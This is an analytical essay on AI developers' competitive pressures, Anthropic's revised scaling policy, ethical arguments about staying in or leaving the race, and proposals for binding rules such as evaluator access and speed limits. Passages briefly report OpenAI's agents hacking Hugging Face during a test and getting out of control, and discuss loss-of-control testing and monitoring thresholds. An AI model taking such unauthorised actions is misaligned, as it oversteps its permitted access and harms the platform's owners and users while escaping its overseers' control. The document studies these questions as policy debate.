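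A company that pauses as soon as it cannot show that a model is safe may therefore pause long before it can convince anyone else of the danger. Karnofsky thinks such a company would have looked deluded in the political climate of early 2026, and that its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that a proposal for a draw is more believable from a competitor who seems likely to win. If he is right, a lone pause could make later regulation less likely, which would remove one of the main reasons for pausing. He does not rule out a lone pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to promise one.

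All of this is a forecast of how people would react, and events at the end of the year allow a partial check. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* describes some critics who thought the company's accompanying proposals did too little and did not treat the company as alarmist. One of them, Congressman Greg Casar, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

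But six weeks is much shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind. People also had reasons to change their minds. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says gave calls for regulation new urgency. Karnofsky could fairly answer that a pause is easier to explain after such an incident than before it.

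### What a developer keeps by staying

Defenders of staying in the market argue that a promise to pause might do little good. They also claim that a careful developer at the frontier does good that it could not do if it fell behind.

One such benefit is safety research. Karnofsky notes that some important dangers may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study before then. A company without such a system would have to study weaker models or depend on what its rivals let it see. Karnofsky also thinks AI systems might greatly speed up safety research, and Amodei adds that they may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

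It is less clear how far behind a company can fall before it loses these benefits. According to Mathur, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that slipped by a few months would still have a very powerful model to study. The argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against keeping a safeguard that delays each release by a month.

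A developer at the frontier may also have more influence on policy. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure can be adopted without unduly slowing the industry, so it is much easier to pass a law requiring something that developers already do. A company that runs filters against weapons research in a successful product can show that the filters work and that customers tolerate them, which critics outside the industry cannot do.

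The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives examples of Anthropic using its position. The company supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 it called for binding tests of frontier models. Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he said had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. The example helps his case for regulation, but it also shows the risk of producing evidence this way, since Anthropic had to build the model first.

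This kind of influence had not produced strong federal rules by February 2026, as Anthropic's own complaint about the political climate shows. A company can also lobby for regulation while keeping its constraints, so the argument supports weakening them only if keeping them would make the company fall so far behind its competitors that lawmakers stopped listening to it.

### The race to the top

The third benefit is influence on rivals, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top" and has made central to his account of why Anthropic exists. One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and the others copy it because they compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

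Amodei uses recruitment to illustrate the process. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and journalists have a similar effect.

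This mechanism is attractive because it can work even if rival executives do not care about safety, as long as they dislike losing good researchers. It also gives them something specific to copy, unlike a general reputation for responsibility.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies when he describes it, so outsiders cannot check how often it works. The blogger thezvi likes the idea and thinks its effects are usually good, but he warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever practice they think it values. The companies they reject may then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

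Anthropic says that some companies have added bioweapons filters similar to its own, which is some evidence of copying beyond the spread of safety frameworks. The filters are the more impressive example, because they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, while a framework can be little more than a document. As with the frameworks, some companies would probably have added filters without Anthropic's example.

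Amodei concedes a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's six-year record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, but he doesn't estimate how much the strategy has sped up AI development.

In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. thezvi responds that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He also considers the safety practices at the "top" of this race woefully inadequate, so he thinks Anthropic encourages others to build superintelligence faster and gets too little safety in return. The two disagree mainly about how much safety is enough. Amodei thinks that with the right choices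 developers can make the risks very small, and on that assumption it is worth spreading good practice even if doing so speeds up development somewhat.

#### Why weaken anything, then?

The race to the top is a better argument for staying in the market than for weakening constraints. Recruits who choose Anthropic can tell the companies they turned down about a practice that Anthropic has and those companies lack, but not if Anthropic has dropped it.

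Karnofsky replies that the promise to pause was never likely to spread. He does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he sees little loss in admitting it. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and better wording to lead to better behaviour. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to match the parts that outsiders can see. For instance, he hopes rivals will feel pressure to publish risk reports as good as Anthropic's.

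This makes the case for weaker constraints consistent but narrower. A developer can justify giving up a constraint that puts it at a large disadvantage and that no rival would have copied, but it has much less reason to give up filters, testing or security measures that others are already copying.

Amodei gives separate reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. By November 2026 he was also convinced that developers needed to slow down and was proposing legislation to make them.

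### The objection of financial interest

If the argument for staying is right, a company is justified in doing what earns it the most money, and the people who make the argument often work for such companies. Although this does not make the argument false, it gives readers a reason to be careful with its premises, since a company has to estimate for itself how careless its rivals are and how much good it does by staying.

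Futurism raises the objection about the February change. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, whose officials were reportedly threatening to cut the company off because it opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on the day Anthropic released the new policy and, according to an Axios report that Futurism cites, gave him an ultimatum to loosen the company's safeguards.

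Two facts count against a direct connection, despite the suggestive timing. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the meeting and months before Anthropic signed the contract. The Pentagon also wanted changes to limits on surveillance and weapons, but the Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate rules, so dropping the promise to pause would not have given Hegseth what he was asking for. Commercial pressure in general is harder to rule out, because Anthropic gives competition as a reason for the change.

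An opinion piece in The American Conservative makes the opposite accusation, that Anthropic would profit from slowing down because strict rules would burden new companies more than large, established ones. It also notes that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Critics can find a financial motive both when Anthropic loosens its own constraints and when it asks for tighter rules on everyone. Both motives may be real, but then motive alone cannot show which of the company's arguments are wrong.

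Anthropic's defenders reply partly by pointing to what it has given up. Mathur reports that besides delaying its next model, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading companies are so close together. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

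These are real costs, but investors may not have minded them. Anthropic had recently gone public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8 percent after the announcement, though one day's trading can have many causes. If shareholders welcomed this delay, it is poor evidence that the company would accept one they opposed. Anthropic had also announced new versions of two of its models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

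Karnofsky replies that a safety-minded company has to care about money to some extent. If Anthropic gave business needs almost no weight, he argues, it would stop being competitive, and its safety practices would be too expensive for other developers to adopt. This argument is consistent with the rest of his position, though a company that cared only about money could also make it.

A more useful reply is to let people without a stake in the company check its reasoning. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The people doing the review, and their superiors, must also have no family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there. Since late April, Anthropic has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

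Such people may be hard to find. Karnofsky acknowledges that many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviewing. The policy also requires a full outside review only when a report covers models able to automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewers can publish their criticism but cannot block a model.

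## The case for keeping the constraints or leaving

The case for staying compares total risk if a developer weakens its constraints with total risk if it does something else. Several critics think this comparison leaves out something important, even if every forecast in it is correct.

### "Someone else will do it"

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that the research will continue even if George refuses, and that the post will then go to another chemist without these scruples, who would probably pursue the work with more zeal. He is offering George the post partly because this other man alarms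 him.

Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's wellbeing, and by that standard George should accept the job. Bernard Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. In their view, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and he must abandon a conviction he has built his life around whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply believes.

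The people who run a company and work for it have convictions as George does, even though the company itself does not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, with noting a reasonably strong argument from virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. On this argument, a decent person does not impose a real risk of extinction on the planet. Thezvi also quotes Rob Bensinger, who says he might have predicted the behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI better had he assumed that their people would impose huge harms on others without asking. The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it, even if a rival would impose the same risk.

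Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reply that the victims of a weapon do not care who designed it. If George's refusal leads the laboratory to make deadlier weapons sooner, other people suffer so that he can keep a clear conscience. The researcher davidad makes a similar argument about AI in a post that thezvi reproduces. He thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer finds such an agreement plausible, so he believes racing gives most people now alive the best chance of a good outcome.

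Bernard Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his companion example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. But an AI developer, unlike Jim, has to guess what will happen if it refuses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued in his resignation thread that rushing to make superhuman AI safe requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available." Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length.

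George's case also gives defenders of weaker constraints less support than they need, because taking the job resembles staying in the market with constraints intact. The older chemist wants George in the post because he would work with less zeal than the other man. If George could keep the post only by matching the other man's output, there would be no reason to prefer him.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) is more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, but argues that people who use this excuse often miscount the consequences, for example by ignoring side effects. A scientist who takes a weapons job may make it easier for colleagues to do the same, and a refusal can lead others to refuse. How much this happens among AI developers depends on how rivals react.

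Another mistake is to assume that an effect too small to notice does no harm. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can detect what any one bandit did, yet all of them go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Similarly, a company whose release adds an undetectable amount to a growing danger is responsible for its share.

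Glover limited this answer to harms that come in degrees. A vote that does not change the winner of an election, for instance, does not cause a fraction of the result. Some AI catastrophes might also have a sharp threshold, but nobody knows where it is. If one of the next hundred releases will cause a disaster, and each is equally likely to do so, then each has a 1 percent chance of causing it.

None of this fully answers the claim that someone else will do it. If another bandit is waiting outside to eat whatever the first hundred leave, the villagers go hungry even if one of the hundred goes home. A consequentialist can then argue for going home only by appealing to side effects, and anyone who thinks the bandit should go home regardless needs something like Bernard Williams's argument.

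### When every developer gives the same reason

Bernard Williams also argued in *Morality* (1972) that if everyone may do a bad thing to prevent someone else from doing a worse one, bad people's actions will lead better people to act badly too. The result could be worse, even by utilitarian standards, than if nobody had started reasoning this way.

AI developers seem to share a reason of this kind. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who works on the supervision of AI systems at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity. He said developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe their rivals are less responsible.

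If three developers of equal size each claim to be safer than the average of the other two, at least one of them is wrong. Two could be right, so this does not show that any particular developer is wrong. But a careless company can make the claim as easily as a careful one, and may even believe it, so outsiders can't use the claim to tell which company is careful.

Suppose an outsider knows that one of three developers is careful but not which. All three say their rivals are worse, so the chance that any given developer is the careful one remains one in three. Suppose also that a careful developer would keep some expensive safeguard 80 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent of the time. The chance that a developer is the careful one then rises to two in three if it keeps the safeguard and falls to one in nine if it drops it. A careful developer that weakens its constraints to stay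 competitive therefore gives up much of the evidence that would distinguish it from the others.

A company's carefulness also depends on what it does. If it adopts a reckless rival's tests, safeguards and release schedule, it can no longer justify its conduct by saying that a less careful company would take its place.

The best reply is that two companies that behave alike today can still act differently if circumstances change. In the assurance game, a developer that wants joint restraint races only because it doubts the others will hold back, and it would stop if they did. Kaplan, in remarks quoted by thezvi, repeats Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them handle catastrophic risk well. A developer that wants joint restraint could help bring about an agreement that one determined to race would block.

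This difference is real, but it doesn't protect anyone from today's models, and outsiders can't confirm it until rivals do their part. thezvi replies to Kaplan that "reality does not grade on a curve," but he expects Anthropic to behave much better than its least responsible major rival because he thinks its leaders will choose to.

Defenders can also say that a developer decides only its own actions, so it doesn't matter what would happen if everyone reasoned the same way. That is correct if its reasoning doesn't affect anyone else. But companies publish their reasons, and thezvi expects Anthropic's endorsement of "race logic" to leave others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

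The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that a company that has decided its participation makes the race better can never decide to stop. This overstates the point, because a developer applying the exit test could conclude that it should leave, for instance if it finds that its own models are more dangerous than its rivals', though it would have to reach that finding about itself. thezvi worries that others' carelessness will serve as an excuse at almost any level of risk. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 might qualify, though its six-week minimum may be too short.

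### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

A developer can show that it is careful by promising what it will do later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by thezvi, says the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. In the assurance game, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A promise that the rival will keep even when that is hard can raise the estimate above two-thirds, but one that lapses as soon as it becomes hard to keep should not change the estimate much.

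People disagree about whether Anthropic's earlier policy was a promise of the first kind. In the 2023 text, the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the required safety procedures. Williams and Freund call this a commitment to pause. But Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and had revised it three times before February 2026.

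thezvi quotes an exception in a later version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that lowering them would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. thezvi thinks the 2026 policy differs in an important way, because Anthropic is now willing to reach such a threshold first.

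Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. He says some employees told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't.

Habryka's main written evidence is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety work. Another commenter had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing, and said the security requirements alone could trigger a pause. He also harshly accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka considers the reply typical of how employees treated anyone who doubted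 that the company would keep to the policy.

After the change, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His original comment fits this reading, since it answered a critic who had complained about clarity. But a reader who learns exactly when a company "commits" to pausing will normally conclude that it intends to pause. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability was about zero.

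Two people at Anthropic who support the new policy concede part of Habryka's case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Habryka says Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as a weaker commitment than other employees did. Drake Thomas says the early versions were full of ambiguities, and that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many employees, including him, made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He thinks this was poor judgement and deserves criticism, but that Habryka's example about critics and Hubinger is a bad one.

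The impression mattered because people acted on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more interested in strict regulation. Thomas expects that the commitments were used to dismiss critics, and agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. He disputes the third charge because, in his view, the policy was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked. Precise thresholds turned out to be very hard to set years in advance, and he thinks it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law.

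Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. He calls the policy "obviously unworkable", given what the company is trying to do, and says Anthropic should never have published it. He also says that people who break promises should face consequences. thezvi agrees that a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove the consequences of breaking it, and gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of silently breaking the policy later.

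Public anger is almost the only thing that enforces a voluntary promise, so there is reason to punish a company for breaking one even when that was the right thing to do. Suppose a developer would lose 10, on some arbitrary scale, by keeping a promise and 12 in public trust by breaking it. It will either keep the promise or decline to make it. If critics forgive every breach that comes with a good excuse, the loss from breaking a promise falls to nearly nothing, and a developer can promise whatever attracts staff and goodwill. The penalty for Anthropic's breach therefore also affects what other companies will promise.

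Defenders reply that a promise made in ignorance can require something harmful, which is why Karnofsky wants to avoid rigid ones. According to thezvi, essentially nobody, including people who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should pause merely because it once said it would. Thomas adds that the old policy led people to ask whether Anthropic was following its rules, and too rarely whether the rules were any good. He hopes critics will now examine the content of its risk reports and safety goals. thezvi answers that statements of intent are harder to criticise productively, and that goals do little to keep a company doing something it no longer wants to do.

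The objection is weaker against a developer that says from the start that its promise depends on what rivals do. Rivals can rely on such a promise, provided they can meet the condition and the developer can tell when they have.

### What a resignation tells the public

Someone who thinks a company's course is wrong can refuse to take part, and the public may learn something from the refusal. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

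He wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes, but that its people believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build the technology themselves. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

A warning is more believable when the person giving it loses something by doing so. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had a financial reason to exaggerate the power of the company's technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have gained from criticism of Anthropic. But he criticised both companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, which would presumably hurt OpenAI too.

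His resignation is much stronger evidence of what insiders fear than of what Anthropic has done. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

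He also told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the exit test would let Anthropic weaken its constraints too far. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, though he had also seen OpenAI from the inside.

The usual reply is that people who leave lose their influence. Coxon can no longer object to Anthropic's next training run, and the company can hire someone less worried to replace him. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 would oppose an unsafe decision. If ten of them resign and only one of the ten replacements shares their concerns, 21 opponents remain, so enough principled resignations could make a company more reckless.

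People can also inform the public without resigning. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and he considered the risk from present models low. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* says Coxon's post gained attention after this confirmation from a more senior colleague. It also reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to regulate the technology.

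But Hubinger was responding to a resignation and might not have written anything that day without one. Marks's account raises a further doubt about influence from the inside. He says more senior AI company employees tend to be more concerned. If so, companies are continuing even though the people with the most influence are already worried, and it is hard to see how much one more worried researcher would change by staying. Anthropic paused its general releases twelve weeks after Coxon left, but much else had happened by then, including the Hugging Face attack in July, so no one can say how much his resignation contributed.

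People who leave one company may also start another. Scripps News notes that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees concerned about safety left to found a company they said would be more responsible. Their departure warned the public, but it also added a competitor to the industry.

When a whole company stops, the public's conclusions depend on the reason it gives. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and put its effort into arguing for a general pause. But he thinks it would be a mistake to stop because the old policy required it. He thinks people would then conclude that the company had committed itself to stopping by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Karnofsky similarly worries that a lone pause would look deluded, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what Anthropic should do now.

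A company that stays can at least say plainly that competition is pushing it into choices it considers dangerous. In April 2026, thezvi complained that Anthropic's leaders had rarely done so. Later that year, Amodei proposed legislation to slow development, which partly addressed the complaint.

A company can also refuse something specific without leaving the market. thezvi credits Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, and has more hope for a developer that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take one later. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, but the refusal may have won it customers elsewhere, since Scripps News reported that Claude topped the iPhone download chart afterwards.

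## The case for rules that bind every developer

The arguments for staying in the market and for leaving it are both about what one developer should do. Some people think no single company's decision can solve the problem, because its rivals can still win customers by being less careful. They want rules that change the conditions under which every developer competes.

Anthropic has said of its own position that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) repeats the remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on an Amodei essay of the same name.

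### How a common rule changes the choice

A careful developer loses customers to rivals that skip its precautions. Suppose a law makes every developer test a new model for 90 days before releasing it. Testing still takes time and money, but impatient customers can't switch to a rival that skips it, so no developer loses market share by testing. The law gives this protection only up to the minimum it sets, so a developer that tests for 120 days can still lose customers during the last 30.

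Rivals also have to obey the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 3 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the law subtracts a penalty of more than 2 from whoever races, holding back is better whatever the rival does. If the penalty is below 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by holding back, while one whose rival races gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. A weak penalty can therefore leave one company holding back alone, which is the outcome careful developers fear most.

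Deterrence depends on the penalty a developer expects, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that an inspector notices the violation. The fine must be above 4 if inspectors notice half of all violations, and above 20 if they notice one in ten. A regulator that can block a model's release can use smaller fines, because blocking the release takes away much of what the violator hoped to gain.

In the assurance game, inspection may be enough on its own, since a developer does best by holding back once it is sure its rival is doing so. Rules about releases are easy to check because anyone can see when a model goes on sale. But outsiders usually can't see when a company starts a training run or uses a new model to develop its successor, so rules about those activities need inspectors with access to the company's systems.

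### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

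The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for less than regulation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz stresses that it asks governments to prepare for a slowdown without calling for one now. He thinks this is why so many people could sign it, since they did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is or whether the time to act had come. The letter binds nobody and names no inspector, though its signatories presumably want someone to develop ways of checking compliance, among other tools.

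The letter's main value may be the information it gives developers about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In an assurance game, developers may race only because each doubts that the others would prefer joint restraint, and a public list of more than a thousand names from rival companies reduces that doubt. But employees do not set their companies' release dates. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying only that progress may "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world will need to pace it. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

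### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment (making models behave as intended). He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, though he did not want training to stop.

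His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps were proposals that depended on rivals or governments.

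In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. The table compares what the law would require with what Anthropic was already doing. It is based on accounts in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing by December 2026 |
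|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents | Publishing risk reports under its own policy |
| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control, and regulators can block training, internal use or release | Working with the evaluator METR, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI, a US government body |
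| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's | Evaluators have started work |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency can extend the wait | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Regulators can block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and a pause in general releases of new frontier models |

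The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps make a stronger one. For the last principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. He proposes no values himself and would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI set them, so much of the law's effect would depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

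The measures in the right-hand column bind Anthropic only as far as it chooses. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, and Amodei himself calls them first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes for everyone, a gap he acknowledges. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that it could grow. The gap fits his argument that companies need a common rule, because a developer acting alone has reason to accept a shorter delay than it would if rivals had to wait too. It also means nobody has yet tested the longer wait.

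Anthropic has taken other steps that a law might not require. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work before the latest transfer of more than 100. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The release pause is supposed to last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.

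These measures should slow the company somewhat, but it was already moving very fast. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei could reply that this shows why voluntary restraint is not enough. According to Diario TI, he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

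### OpenAI's proposals

On 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The call had no legal force, since only legislators could make such rules law.

The company's next major proposal relied less on government. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November under the names of Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor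 what its model does.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to compare models from different companies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Regulators could calculate it without relying on a company's description of its model, provided they had access to the model and used text it was not trained on. But perplexity doesn't measure how much harm a model could do, since two models with equal perplexity might differ greatly at hacking, for instance because one had more training in it or better tools. Diario TI says Amodei welcomed the measure as a step toward a common yardstick.

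With such a yardstick, everyone could see when a developer has reached a threshold, but someone still has to take the measurement and act on it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's November proposal relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives government no specific role. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules, although companies could draft standards that a law later enforces.

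OpenAI has also held back voluntarily. Anews reports that the company paused training and tests of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that it now cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents had got out of control, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do without an embarrassing incident. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI also said in September that it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

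### Promises that take effect only if rivals join

Without a law, a developer can promise to hold back if its rivals make the same promise. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer that holds back unconditionally gets 0 if its rival races. A developer that makes the conditional promise gets 4 if its rival joins. If the rival refuses and races, the promise never takes effect and the developer gets 2, the same as if it had promised nothing.

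Conditional promises suit the assurance game because, once both developers have joined, neither gains by cheating, since racing alone is worth only 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers have just as much reason to make these promises, but either could then raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking its promise, so the arrangement would also need penalties. In both games, developers need to know whether the others are complying, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

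With more than two developers, someone has to decide how many must join before the promise takes effect. Suppose each of six developers has an independent 90 percent chance of joining. All six would join 53 percent of the time, and at least five would 89 percent of the time. Requiring only five makes an agreement much more likely, but it may leave the sixth racing while the other five hold back.

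A conditional promise also does not constrain a company that expects the condition never to be met. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's Charter in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The quoted clause does not specify who decides whether a project is safety-conscious or close enough, so a rival cannot know what it would have to do to trigger the promise.

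A more useful promise would name the companies that must join, specify what each must do, and let an outsider judge whether they have done it. Anthropic could, for example, offer to lengthen its 14-day wait to 60 days once OpenAI and Google accept the same wait and the same inspectors. If they refused, the public would at least learn that Anthropic was not the only obstacle.

### What competitors may agree on

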